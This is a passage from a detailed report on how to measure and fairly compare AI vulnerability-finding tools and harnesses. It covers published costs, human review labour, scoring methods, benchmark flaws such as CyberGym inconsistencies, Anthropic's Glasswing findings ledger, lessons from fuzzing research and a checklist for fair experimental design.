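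A stronger model can also be cheaper to run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed. Its successful runs also cost substantially less, assuming the same price per token.

### What published costs include

Companies have published costs for several of the searches, but the figures cover different things.

| Search | Published cost | What it paid for | Work by people |
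|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | About 1,000 runs with Mythos Preview | Set-up, and validation before disclosure |
| Anthropic, FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several hundred runs with Mythos Preview | The same |
| Vidoc Security | Under $30 per file | Scanning one file; unclear whether this covers one attempt or several | Choosing the file and judging the answers |
| AISLE, nano-analyzer | Under $100 | API fees for scans of two kernels and tests of six models | Reviewing the top 30 to 40 findings |
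| clearbluejar | About $12 | All runs with two models, including retries | Reading the findings against the code |
| Hacktron, own harness | About $12 | Finding the two known flaws again; model not stated | Final triage, which the test left out |
| Hacktron, Claude Code | About $200 | Tokens for the session that first found the flaws | One to two days of a researcher's work |

Hacktron compares $12 spent on finding two flaws it already knew about with $200 spent on discovering them, so the two prices are for different jobs. It estimates that running a large model over the files in a simple loop would have cost thousands of dollars.

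Anthropic spent roughly 200 times as much as AISLE on searching OpenBSD. Anthropic's search produced the crash flaw and several dozen other findings, whereas AISLE had only unconfirmed candidates to report, so its cost per confirmed OpenBSD flaw could not yet be calculated. AISLE's FreeBSD scan found at least one confirmed bug for under $100, not counting the time spent on review.

Prices per token are even less informative. By Fort's price list, GPT-5.4 cost more than three times as much per token as GPT-5.4-mini. But a run in Hacktron's harness cost only 20% more with GPT-5.4, because GPT-5.4-mini reported 16 times as many findings and each one led to further calls.

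Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For vulnerability searches, the cost should include the time people spend on wrong findings. Which tool is cheaper can depend on whether that time is counted. Suppose, for example, that a reviewer's time costs $50 per finding.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per API call | **$0.01** | $2 |
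| Calls per scan | 50,000 | 100 |
| Cost per scan | $500 | **$200** |
| Findings | 200 | 4 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 2 |
| API cost per confirmed vulnerability | **$50** | $100 |
| Total cost per confirmed vulnerability, with review | $1,050 | **$200** |

Tool A costs less per call, but tool B costs less per scan. A also costs less per confirmed vulnerability, until the reviewer's pay is included and B becomes cheaper. A company might still sensibly choose A. It would pay $10,100 more than with B and find eight more vulnerabilities. That is about $1,260 for each additional vulnerability, which is a low price if an attacker would otherwise find them.

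According to The Next Web, AISLE claims that its Snapshot product is about ten times as cost-efficient as models like Mythos, with a false-positive rate under 5%. The cost advantage could be large or nonexistent, depending on which costs AISLE means.

### Human labour

Hacktron's $200 session shows how much a person can contribute to a result credited to a model. A researcher chose the program, gave Claude Code a set of security instructions, asked for five passes and then suggested a specific kind of configuration to examine. At $1,000 a day, the researcher's time would have cost five to ten times as much as the tokens.

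AISLE's results on curl depended on people too. Stenberg writes that the findings were "backed up by a team of skilled humans", while Fort calls the system that searched curl in August "autonomous". Both descriptions can be accurate, because a harness may search without help while people choose its targets, decide when to rerun it and select what to report. Similarly, AISLE says its system has "autonomously discovered, triaged" and fixed hundreds of flaws, but Fort credits AISLE's three FreeBSD discoveries to Rogers, who was using the system.

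On the general-model side, a person directed the "hand-driven" Mythos scan of curl in May, and nobody has published how long it took. Anthropic says people gave Mythos Preview no help after the first prompt for almost all the flaws it found. But Carlini and colleagues chose to focus on memory errors, partly because they had the experience to validate them efficiently.

People can also change a tool's apparent quality after the search by filtering its findings. Suppose a harness produces 100 findings, 20 of them real, and an engineer discards 70 wrong ones and 2 real ones. The maintainers receive 28 reports, 18 of them real, so they see a precision of 64%, although the harness alone had a precision of 20%.

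Outsiders rarely have the figures to correct for differences in budget, repeated runs and human work. In its announcements about curl, AISLE does not say how many runs its searches took, how many hours its engineers spent or how many findings they discarded. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model OSS Scanner uses or how often it rescans a project. Hacktron is unusually open about tokens and working time, but its benchmark left out the human triage that its customers get.

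None of the published cost figures includes the maintainers' time. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that better reports take longer to assess. Even at three hours each, OSS Scanner's 45 reports would have taken curl's maintainers 135 hours, or 27 hours for each of the five vulnerabilities they accepted.

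## How should findings be checked and scored?

To score a list of findings, a person or a program must decide which of them are right. Testers use five main methods to do this, and each leads to different errors.

| Method | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Match to a list of known flaws | The finding describes a flaw on the list | Real flaws that nobody had listed |
| Automatic oracle | The program fails in a way the check can detect | Flaws that cause no such failure |
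| Model as judge | A model agrees with the finding | Mistakes that the finder and the judge share |
| Expert review | A specialist could confirm the flaw | Flaws that the reviewer misunderstands or has no time for |
| Maintainer acceptance | The project considers it a security problem | Real bugs below the project's threshold |

### Known lists and crash checks

A list of known flaws makes scoring easy and repeatable, and it gives testers the total they need to calculate recall. But scoring against the list counts every unlisted finding as a mistake. Suppose a tool reports eight flaws, of which four are on the list, three are real but previously unnoticed, and one is wrong. Its measured precision would be 50%, although its true precision is 88%. This error grows as tools improve, because better tools find more of the real flaws missing from the list.

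An automatic oracle doesn't need a list, because it runs the program. A working exploit is good evidence that something breaks, and Semgrep's founder calls it "an infallible authority" on whether an issue is real, but it may not show what broke. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes a test on HarfBuzz, a text layout library, where the task was to trigger a known flaw in the code that reads one kind of font table. The model GLM-5.3 instead crashed the program through a different flaw, in another font parser. It passed because the fixed version happened to repair that flaw too.

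Crash oracles also favour tools that are good at finding memory errors. For missing access checks, a tester can write a different oracle, such as one that checks whether one test account can open another's records. Somebody must first specify what the program should forbid, though. Some crashes happen only occasionally, so the system in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) submits each successful input several times and rejects those that do not crash the program reliably.

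### Models, experts and maintainers as judges

A model can judge thousands of findings, including kinds that no crash detector covers. Ding and Wu had a model check the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of past vulnerabilities, for inconsistencies. They ran the check twice with the same prompt, and the model gave the same answer both times for 1,400 tasks. Experts settled the other 107 and found that both of the model's answers were wrong for four of them. Ding and Wu point out that agreement doesn't show accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake twice. They had reviewers check a sample of the agreed answers without seeing the model's verdicts, which led to two corrections.

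Judges can also reject valid findings, as the rechecking stage did in Galea Curmi and Wilde's study. The comparison is fair only if the judge scores every competitor, which did not happen in Semgrep's August benchmark.

Experts make mistakes too. Semgrep's founder recalls a senior researcher who dismissed a model's finding, saying the exploit code did not work. The model then showed that the researcher was wrong. Lack of time is a more common problem. Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

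Maintainers know best how people use their software, and they have to deal with the consequences of the verdict. At curl, seven experienced maintainers assess the reports and decide the severity of each accepted flaw together with the person who reported it. But acceptance also depends on what a project has promised to protect, and the threshold can change, as curl's did in the autumn. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes scans of its open-source projects that start from each project's threat model, a statement of which attacks the project is meant to resist. This let maintainers limit the findings to those within the model. A tool given this document would probably have a higher acceptance rate than the same tool without it, even if it found no more flaws.

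Early verdicts can also change. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) covers the first 34 OSS Scanner reports that curl made public. By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers had confirmed six as vulnerabilities, rejected 19 and not yet assessed nine. Stenberg later counted five vulnerabilities among all 45 reports, so the maintainers apparently changed their minds about at least one.

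### AISLE's tests on safe code

The day after AISLE published its first test on the FreeBSD flaw, Chase Brower objected on X. Brower had given GPT-OSS-20b the corrected version of the function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and ran seven models three times on each version. The original post also included harmless code that looks dangerous. The table combines the results, though some of Gemma's runs are missing.

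| Model | Flagged the vulnerable function | Cleared the fixed function | Cleared the harmless code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | No |

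Every model flagged the vulnerable function in every completed run, but only GPT-OSS-120b cleared the fixed version all three times. The models wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of the 19 runs on the fixed code. Their most common argument was that a negative length could pass the new check, but FreeBSD stores the length as a number that cannot be negative.

For GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, the answer "vulnerable" therefore carried no information about which version of the code they were given. Their perfect detection scores could reflect a tendency to answer "vulnerable" regardless of the code, which Fort thinks the prompt probably encouraged. The test is also harder than ordinary scanning, because a repaired function looks almost the same as the broken one, while most safe functions look nothing like a flaw. The result of 13 of 19 is therefore not an estimate of how often these models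 would raise false alarms across a whole program. With only three runs, a model that clears the fixed code every time could still have a true success rate as low as 29%, at the 95% confidence level.

The harmless code comes from a public benchmark by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. It is a short Java program that seems to allow SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The program puts a fixed word, the user's input and another fixed word in a list, in that order. It then removes the first item and uses the second of the two that remain, which is always the other fixed word, so the user's input never reaches the database.

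Fort tested more than 25 models on this code and found something close to "inverse scaling", with small models doing better than large ones. The pattern is weak, since OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all gave the right answer, although GPT-OSS-120b failed where its smaller version succeeded. The marking was also inconsistent. In the main text, Fort lists Sonnet 4.6 as passing and every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as failing, but in the appendix he grades both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 as borderline. Such cases are hard to mark because the code is safe only by accident, and a small edit could make it exploitable. A warning about this is useful, even if a strict scorer counts it as a false alarm.

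The two tests also rank the models differently. The three that cleared the harmless code every time never cleared the fixed FreeBSD function, and GPT-OSS-120b did the opposite. Fort takes the false alarms as evidence that the system around a model is essential. They show that most of these models needed a filter, but GPT-OSS-120b's result on the FreeBSD code suggests that choosing a better model could also reduce false alarms.

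### Why real flaws are rare among findings

Filtering matters most when real flaws are rare, because false alarms then far outnumber them even at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, and a model flags all 20 along with 5% of the 9,980 safe ones. It produces 499 false alarms, and its precision is 20/519, or just under 4%.

The model already has perfect recall, so finding more flaws can't help. To reach a precision of 50% through better detection alone, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2%. The alternative is to check the findings again. Each check changes the odds that a finding is real:

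odds after = odds before × (share of real flaws kept ÷ share of false alarms kept).

Suppose each later check keeps 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false alarms, so that it multiplies the odds by nine.

| Stage | Real flaws | Safe functions still on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
| After detection | 20 | 499 | 3.9% |
| After one check | 18 | About 50 | 26.5% |
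| After two checks | About 16 | About 5 | 76.4% |

Two imperfect checks turn an almost useless list into a good one, though they also discard about four real flaws. This is why filtering is one of a harness's main tasks, even when its model detects flaws well. The second check works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. A checker that accepts everything, as GPT-OSS-20b did with the two FreeBSD functions, leaves the odds that a finding is real unchanged.

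Without a filter, people have to review the findings, which can cost far more than the scan. In slides from October 2026, Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. At the same pace, the 519 findings in the made-up example would take about 260 hours to review, or 13 hours for each real flaw.

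### What counts as one flaw?

Counting crashes can overstate or understate the number of bugs. As Ding and Wu explain, one mistake can make a program crash in several places and in different ways, while two separate mistakes can crash it in the same function. Scoring by crash location would count the single mistake several times and the two separate mistakes only once. Scoring by cause is more accurate, but someone has to trace each crash back through the code.

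Public identifiers such as CVEs don't give a consistent count of findings. Anthropic's records include a single FreeBSD finding with two CVEs, whose title names two flaws in different parts of the operating system. Mozilla put 316 Firefox bugs under three CVEs. Scoring by CVE would count the FreeBSD finding as two and each Firefox bug as about a hundredth, on average.

Duplicates also arise when several people run the same tools, which Stenberg notes happens at curl. A second report can be correct but useless to the maintainers. It is better to record separately whether a finding is correct and whether it is new, because counting a duplicate as a false alarm would understate the tool's accuracy, and counting it as a discovery would overstate what the tool added.

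Whether ordinary bugs count as correct findings affects the score even more. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) said curl's maintainers had confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, which was back at or above the rate before AI tools became common. Stenberg later estimated that ordinary bugs made up about another 43% of the year's reports before OSS Scanner's batch. Taken together, these figures put the reports' precision at about 16% if only vulnerabilities count and 59% if any real problem does. A team that wants a more reliable program might prefer the second figure, but the first is the right one for a claim about finding vulnerabilities.

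Weighting findings by severity makes a score depend on another judgement, how serious each flaw is. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. If a scoring system gave ten points for a high or critical flaw and one for any other valid flaw, these findings would score 17,520 points under the model's ratings and 11,433 under the reviewers' ratings, or 35% less. An unweighted count of valid findings would fall by only 9%.

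Maintainers may be stricter still. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article from a German site about AI, cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers don't grade every report, so the two percentages may not cover the same findings.

### Anthropic's public ledger

All these choices affect how people read the results of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos and other Claude models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, analysed the version of 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave its count in Infosecurity Magazine:

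| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| **Total** | **7,349** |

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 of Anthropic's findings, a fix rate of 0.6%, and calls the result "a staggering failure". But the 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it, and maintainers can't fix candidates that nobody has reported to them. On the same date, Anthropic (2026) said it had reported 5,087 findings and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched, a rate of 12.4%. According to KIberblick, the 629 figure is higher than 217 because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. KIberblick runs its own vulnerability-finding service, but readers can check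 both numbers on Anthropic's pages.

The other rows are easy to misread too. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers, without independent review, and says these may contain false positives, yet Poireault describes the 5,276 findings in the first three rows as validated vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate in the ledger is a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, therefore mainly shows that Anthropic had counted some flaws twice, although VulnCheck links it to other people finding the same flaws first. After marking the duplicates, Anthropic lowered its published totals. "Withdrawn" also covers entries that Anthropic edited and then replaced, so a withdrawn finding isn't necessarily wrong.

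VulnCheck has a stronger case when it questions Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that outside firms confirmed as real (6,009 of 6,376). The reviewed findings are only a sixth of all candidates and aren't a random sample, because Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. The rate also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is strong evidence that the model described real defects, but much weaker evidence of how many new vulnerabilities a maintainer would accept, as OSS Scanner's 11% at curl shows. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, sign of impact.

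### Do benchmarks of known flaws measure finding?

Benchmarks avoid many of these problems by using flaws that people have already found and fixed. CyberGym is probably the best known for vulnerabilities. An agent gets the source code of a vulnerable program and has to produce an input that crashes it but does not crash the fixed version. As *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains, the agent can try inputs and see the results, but only its final one counts. The benchmark has four levels:

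- Level 0 gives the agent only the source code.
- Level 1, the main setting, adds a description of the flaw.
- Level 2 adds a report of the original crash.
- Level 3 adds the patch and the fixed source code.

Anthropic calls CyberGym a "vulnerability-finding benchmark" and says that models went from finding under 20% of its flaws in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026. If those scores come from the main setting, where the agent is given a description of the flaw, "reproducing" would be more accurate than "finding". The agent still has the hard task of locating the code and working out how to trigger the flaw, but it doesn't have to discover that the flaw exists. The April tests on whole files showed how much that can matter.

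Level 0 is closer to real searching, but the scoring doesn't suit it because the check still compares the program with one particular patched version. An agent that finds a different, real flaw will usually crash both versions and fail.

The check is also imperfect at Level 1. Ding and Wu found inconsistencies in 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%). In 205 of them, the "fixed" version still contains a flaw that fits the description, so an agent can complete the task as described and still fail. In another 110, the description and the patch refer to a different flaw from the one in the crash report.

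Ding and Wu then examined a complete Level 1 run by GLM-5.3, which had passed 1,286 tasks, or 85.3%. In 89 of these, the input had triggered the wrong flaw, and in ten more there was too little evidence to tell. Removing all 99 lowers the score to 78.8%. Wrong flaws made up about 21% of the passes on inconsistent tasks, compared with 3.7% on the others, so repairing the tasks would remove only part of the problem. A model made many of these judgements, which Ding and Wu say need independent confirmation. The corrected score may also be too low, because another 149 inputs crashed both versions and some of them may have hit the right flaw. But a possible error of six or seven points is larger than many of the gaps developers report between harnesses.

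SEC-bench, an older benchmark with 200 flaws from 29 projects, tests reproduction and patching as separate tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) points out that SEC-bench does not test whether a patched program still works, so a patch could pass by disabling the feature that contained the flaw. Each task in CyberGym-E2E's own benchmark requires the agent to find a flaw, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch that fixes it and passes the developers' tests. The benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects, with a median of about 613,000 lines of code per task. Agents were good at patching but had much more trouble finding and triggering the flaws, which supports the view that reproducing a described flaw is easier than finding one.

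CyberGym-E2E's selection of flaws limits what it can show about other code. All of the flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, so a fuzzer can trigger them and a crash detector can catch them. Shi and colleagues also discarded about half of their candidates because the fix had an uninformative description or was mixed with unrelated changes, and dropped more when the program would not build or had inadequate tests. For half of the remaining flaws, the fix changed seven lines or fewer. A harness could do well on such flaws and still miss most of what AISLE found in curl in August.

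Models may also have been trained on the answers. OSS-Fuzz flaws and their fixes are public, and so is the OWASP code, which Fort thinks is almost certainly in the training data of large models. The tests in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* kept agents from looking up the flaws or the benchmark online, but that can't remove what a model learned in training. Training on the current version of a function might be enough for a model to detect that the old version lacks a check, even without recalling the flaw report.

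Testers can reduce this problem by using flaws that became public after a model's training ended. The method behind CyberGym-E2E can turn new OSS-Fuzz flaws into tasks, but each batch will probably end up in the training data of later models. Searching current code for unreported flaws avoids the problem altogether, but testers cannot measure recall that way.

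## How should a fair comparison be designed?

A maintainer choosing a tool and a researcher studying harnesses need different tests. The maintainer gets the model, the harness and the vendor's staff together, so the maintainer's test can compare products that differ in all three. The researcher has to run the same model with and without the harness, because otherwise a difference between models could explain the result. Companies often draw conclusions about harnesses from comparisons of products.

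| Question | What has to stay the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which product should a project use? | The code, the judges and the customer's total cost | The model, harness and staff |
| Does the harness add anything? | The model, code, judges and budget | The harness |
| Does a newer model add anything? | The harness, code, judges and budget | The model |
| Which part of a harness matters? | The model and the rest of the harness | That part |

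How much a test can prove also depends on whether it compares complete systems or models alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used results from 22 agent benchmarks to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up if conditions changed. Rankings of complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models alone scored 0.15 to 0.84, partly because changing the harness could change their order. Even an unlimited number of tasks would have raised a benchmark's score for model rankings by about 0.10 at most.

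Their formula for the reliability of a model ranking explains why:

*M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*th*)).

When models are tested on *t* tasks in *h* harnesses, the share of variation in their average scores that comes from lasting differences between them is *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *H*/*h* + *E*/(*th*)). Here *M* is the variation from those lasting differences, *T* from models doing better on particular tasks, *H* from models suiting particular harnesses, and *E* from everything else. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain *t*, but not *H*/*h*. If *H* is as large as *M*, the share can't exceed 0.5 with one harness, however many tasks the test includes, but it can approach 0.8 with four.

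Hardy and colleagues' main data come from web, science and programming tasks, and *H* may be smaller in security work. *SecProbe* found that models ranked in broadly the same order in both of its harnesses. But a researcher has to use more than one harness to learn whether the ranking holds.

### Lessons from fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers ran into many of these problems years ago. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees, Ruef and colleagues reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found a flaw in every evaluation. They then ran two fuzzers, AFL and its successor AFLFast, repeatedly on the same programs. On one program, nm, three ordinary decisions about the test each changed the outcome.

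| Decision | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | One run each: AFL about 1,200 crashes, AFLFast about 800 | Median of 30 runs: AFL 448, AFLFast 1,239 |
| Running time | 6 hours: AFL 0, AFLFast 4 | 24 hours: AFL 14, AFLFast 8 |
| Starting input | An empty file: AFL 448, AFLFast 1,239 | A valid file: AFL 23, AFLFast 24 |

A researcher could have picked any of these tests in good faith. Counting bugs was also a problem. On another program, a common method of removing duplicates left 57,142 "unique" crashes, but nine fixes eliminated all of them.

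Six years later, Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing*, checked 150 newer papers from leading conferences and found that many had ignored this advice. Of these papers, 63% used no statistical test, and 23% left out a relevant competitor or even the tool the new one was built on. Eight papers divided computing resources unfairly, and in four of them the new fuzzer got extra time to prepare before the timed run began.

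The study's CVE findings are directly relevant to the curl counts. Of the 150 papers, 59 claimed a total of 662 CVEs, and Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 of them.

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or acknowledged | 145 | 43% |
| Still reserved, with no public details | 88 | 26% |
| Ignored by the project | 69 | 20% |
| Invalid | 37 | 11% |

Excluding reserved CVEs, 58% were valid. Some of the ignored CVEs were in programs that their developers had abandoned years earlier, and one bug had six CVEs. Schloegel and colleagues recommend that, ideally, only maintainers request CVEs. Curl already works this way, so a curl CVE is much better evidence than a typical CVE in these papers.

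A useful control for a security harness would make as many model calls as the harness does, but without its security-specific planning. If the control found as many flaws, the harness's results could not be credited to its planning. Schloegel and colleagues ran a similar test on the fuzzer DARWIN, which uses an evolutionary method to decide how to alter its inputs. When they replaced that method with random choices, they found no statistically significant difference in performance.

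### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

Official guidance on AI testing contains little about how to compare harnesses. NIST, the US standards agency, announced a draft guide to benchmark testing in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover tests of agents. It lists scaffolding design among the additional difficulties of testing them.

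METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. METR runs these tests in its own simple harnesses, and some readers suspected that the models would do much better in Claude Code or Codex, which would mean METR was underrating them. This is a question of elicitation, or drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible.

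METR (2026) ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own harnesses. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code outperformed METR's harnesses in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Several of METR's checks would suit a security test. METR gave each model the same number of tokens in both harnesses. Because Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still seemed to be improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the result barely changed. METR also searched the runs for cheating and corrected a scoring error that had rejected correct answers containing stray spaces or line breaks.

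METR looked for such errors mainly where Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than its own harness. Correcting errors on only one side could change the result of a close comparison. Here it would have helped Claude Code and Codex, which still did not outperform METR's harnesses. On the other hand, preliminary results suggested that METR had already paired each model with the better of its own two harnesses for that model.

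The result shows that a popular, elaborate harness can fail to beat a simple loop when both have the same model and budget. But none of these tasks was a search for unknown vulnerabilities, so we can't conclude that security harnesses add little.

### A checklist

Each choice in a fair design removes one rival explanation for the result.

| Design choice | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Every model runs in every harness | A better model, or a harness that suits only one model |
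| The baseline is a strong general coding agent | A weak opponent |
| All set-ups search one frozen version of the code, with the same documents and basic tools | Easier code or extra information |
| All set-ups have the same budget for computing and labour | Higher spending |
| Each combination runs many times | Luck |
| All searches start together and share nothing | Earlier searches that removed the easy flaws |
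| Judges see one pool of findings without their sources | A judge who favours one tool |
| The testers publish their rules in advance | A score chosen to suit the result |
| The testers report every finding and every failed run | A display of successes only |
| Independent people operate the tools | The maker's skill, effort or hindsight |

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that separating the effect of the model from that of the harness requires testing at least two models, each in the same two harnesses. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved them by 2.5 to 5.

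In one comparison, the models were deliberately chosen for their similar scores, and the weakest harness could not retry after an error. Choosing similar models and very different harnesses makes the harness look more important, and the opposite choice would favour the model. A fair test should therefore use models and harnesses that a customer would seriously consider, and report the effects for those products rather than a general ratio of harness effect to model effect.

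**The baseline.** Gains from a newer model can be mistaken for gains from a better harness. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, reports that plain Codex with GPT-5.5 beat the 91% published for PentestGPT V2, a purpose-built system that used the older Opus 4.5. Codex did worse and cost more with two detailed prompts written for the task than with its default settings. The baseline should therefore be an unmodified agent with the same model as the harness, and a second baseline could add the simple instructions a competent user would write.

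Researchers have to decide which tools belong to the harness. If a security harness includes a debugger and the general agent has none, the test measures the debugger as well as the planning. Giving both systems the debugger isolates the planning, but may leave part of what a customer pays for out of the comparison. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched the tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions of four general harnesses, but kept each one's own prompts and working loop. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also fixed the model version and the system that served it, which matters because the same model can score differently when different companies host it.

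**Budgets.** Calls a harness makes to plan, summarise or check its work should count towards its budget, as they do in *MedicalHarness*. Otherwise the harness could get the same uncounted head start as the four fuzzers. The budget should also include the hours people spend setting up and tuning each tool. Since the ranking of AFL and AFLFast reversed between 6 and 24 hours, testers should report results at several budget sizes.

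Three runs of each set-up are too few for the usual rank-based test, which estimates how often chance alone would put one set-up's scores so far above the other's. Six scores can be divided between two set-ups, three each, in 20 ways, and in two of these one set-up has the top three scores. Even this most extreme result would therefore happen by chance 10% of the time. With four runs each, this falls to 2.9%. Schloegel and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, or a number calculated in advance. *My Fuzzer Beats Them All! (2021)*, another study of fuzzing tests, uses 30 by default.

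Testers should also separate a run that finds nothing from one that breaks down. *When Agents Fail* reports how often a run ends normally with a usable answer, right or wrong. That rate would have helped in Snyk's test of DeepSec, where Tal and colleagues found that one model matched 37 of the 56 flaws within its reach, while another matched only one and barely seemed to function.

Before judges assess the findings, an independent person should merge duplicates, remove the tools' names and rewrite each report in the same short format. Hiding the source from the judges (blinding) is hard without the rewriting, because someone who regularly judges a tool's reports may recognise its style. The tester keeps a private record of which tools reported each flaw, so that the judges assess it only once and every tool that found it gets credit.

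The pool also gives a substitute for recall on real code, where nobody knows the total number of flaws. If the judges confirm 40 flaws in the pool and one tool found 20 of them, its relative recall is 50%. Its true recall is probably lower, because there may be flaws that no tool found. The ratio between the tools' scores is still correct, because each tool's count is divided by the same total.

A test that uses code with known flaws can also include fixed versions of that code, so that a tool that flags everything scores badly. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) does this with 265 flawed code changes. It also runs GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 in both a general and a security harness, but each security harness came from the same company as its model, so the design can't show whether either harness would help the other company's model.

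A fair comparison needs rules fixed in advance. Researchers can do this by preregistering the study, which means publishing its questions, methods and main measure before collecting results. For a vulnerability search, the preregistration would include the budget, the deadline, what counts as one flaw, and which technical failures justify a rerun. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) states predictions that the results could contradict, for example that the strongest models will gain least from a better harness.

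Independent operators may know a tool less well than its maker, which could hide its strengths. Each vendor could configure its tool on practice projects, then hand it to the independent operators for testing on unseen projects. According to Defense One (2026), NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme already tests models on unseen data, though its first tests concern image analysis.

### A worked example

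In this invented test, models A and B each run in a general coding agent and in a security harness. Each of the five projects contains 20 known flaws. The table shows how many flaws each combination finds, averaged over ten runs and rounded.

| Project | A, general | A, security | B, general | B, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
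| 4 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total of 100** | **32** | **52** | **48** | **60** |

The security harness raises model A's recall by 20 percentage points and model B's by 12, an average harness effect of 16 points. Switching from A to B adds 16 points in the general agent and 8 in the security harness, an average model effect of 12 points. The interaction is 12 − 20, or −8 points, which means B gains 8 points less from the harness than A does.

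A company that published only the results for model A in its own harness and model B in the general agent would report that A won by 52 to 48, although B does better than A in both harnesses.

The harness helps more on some projects than others, so its average effect may not apply elsewhere. Averaged over the two models, it adds 5.5 flaws on project 2 but only one on each of projects 3 and 5. If the five projects are a fair sample of a larger group, the 95% interval for the average harness effect is 3 to 29 percentage points. The model effect varies less between projects, with an interval of 9 to 15 points. Someone choosing a harness for a new project can therefore expect some benefit, but not necessarily the 16-point average found here.

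A real report would add false alarms, severity and cost for each combination.

### How many flaws does a test need?

Suppose one set-up has a true recall of 40% and another 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of flaws needed for each set-up is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

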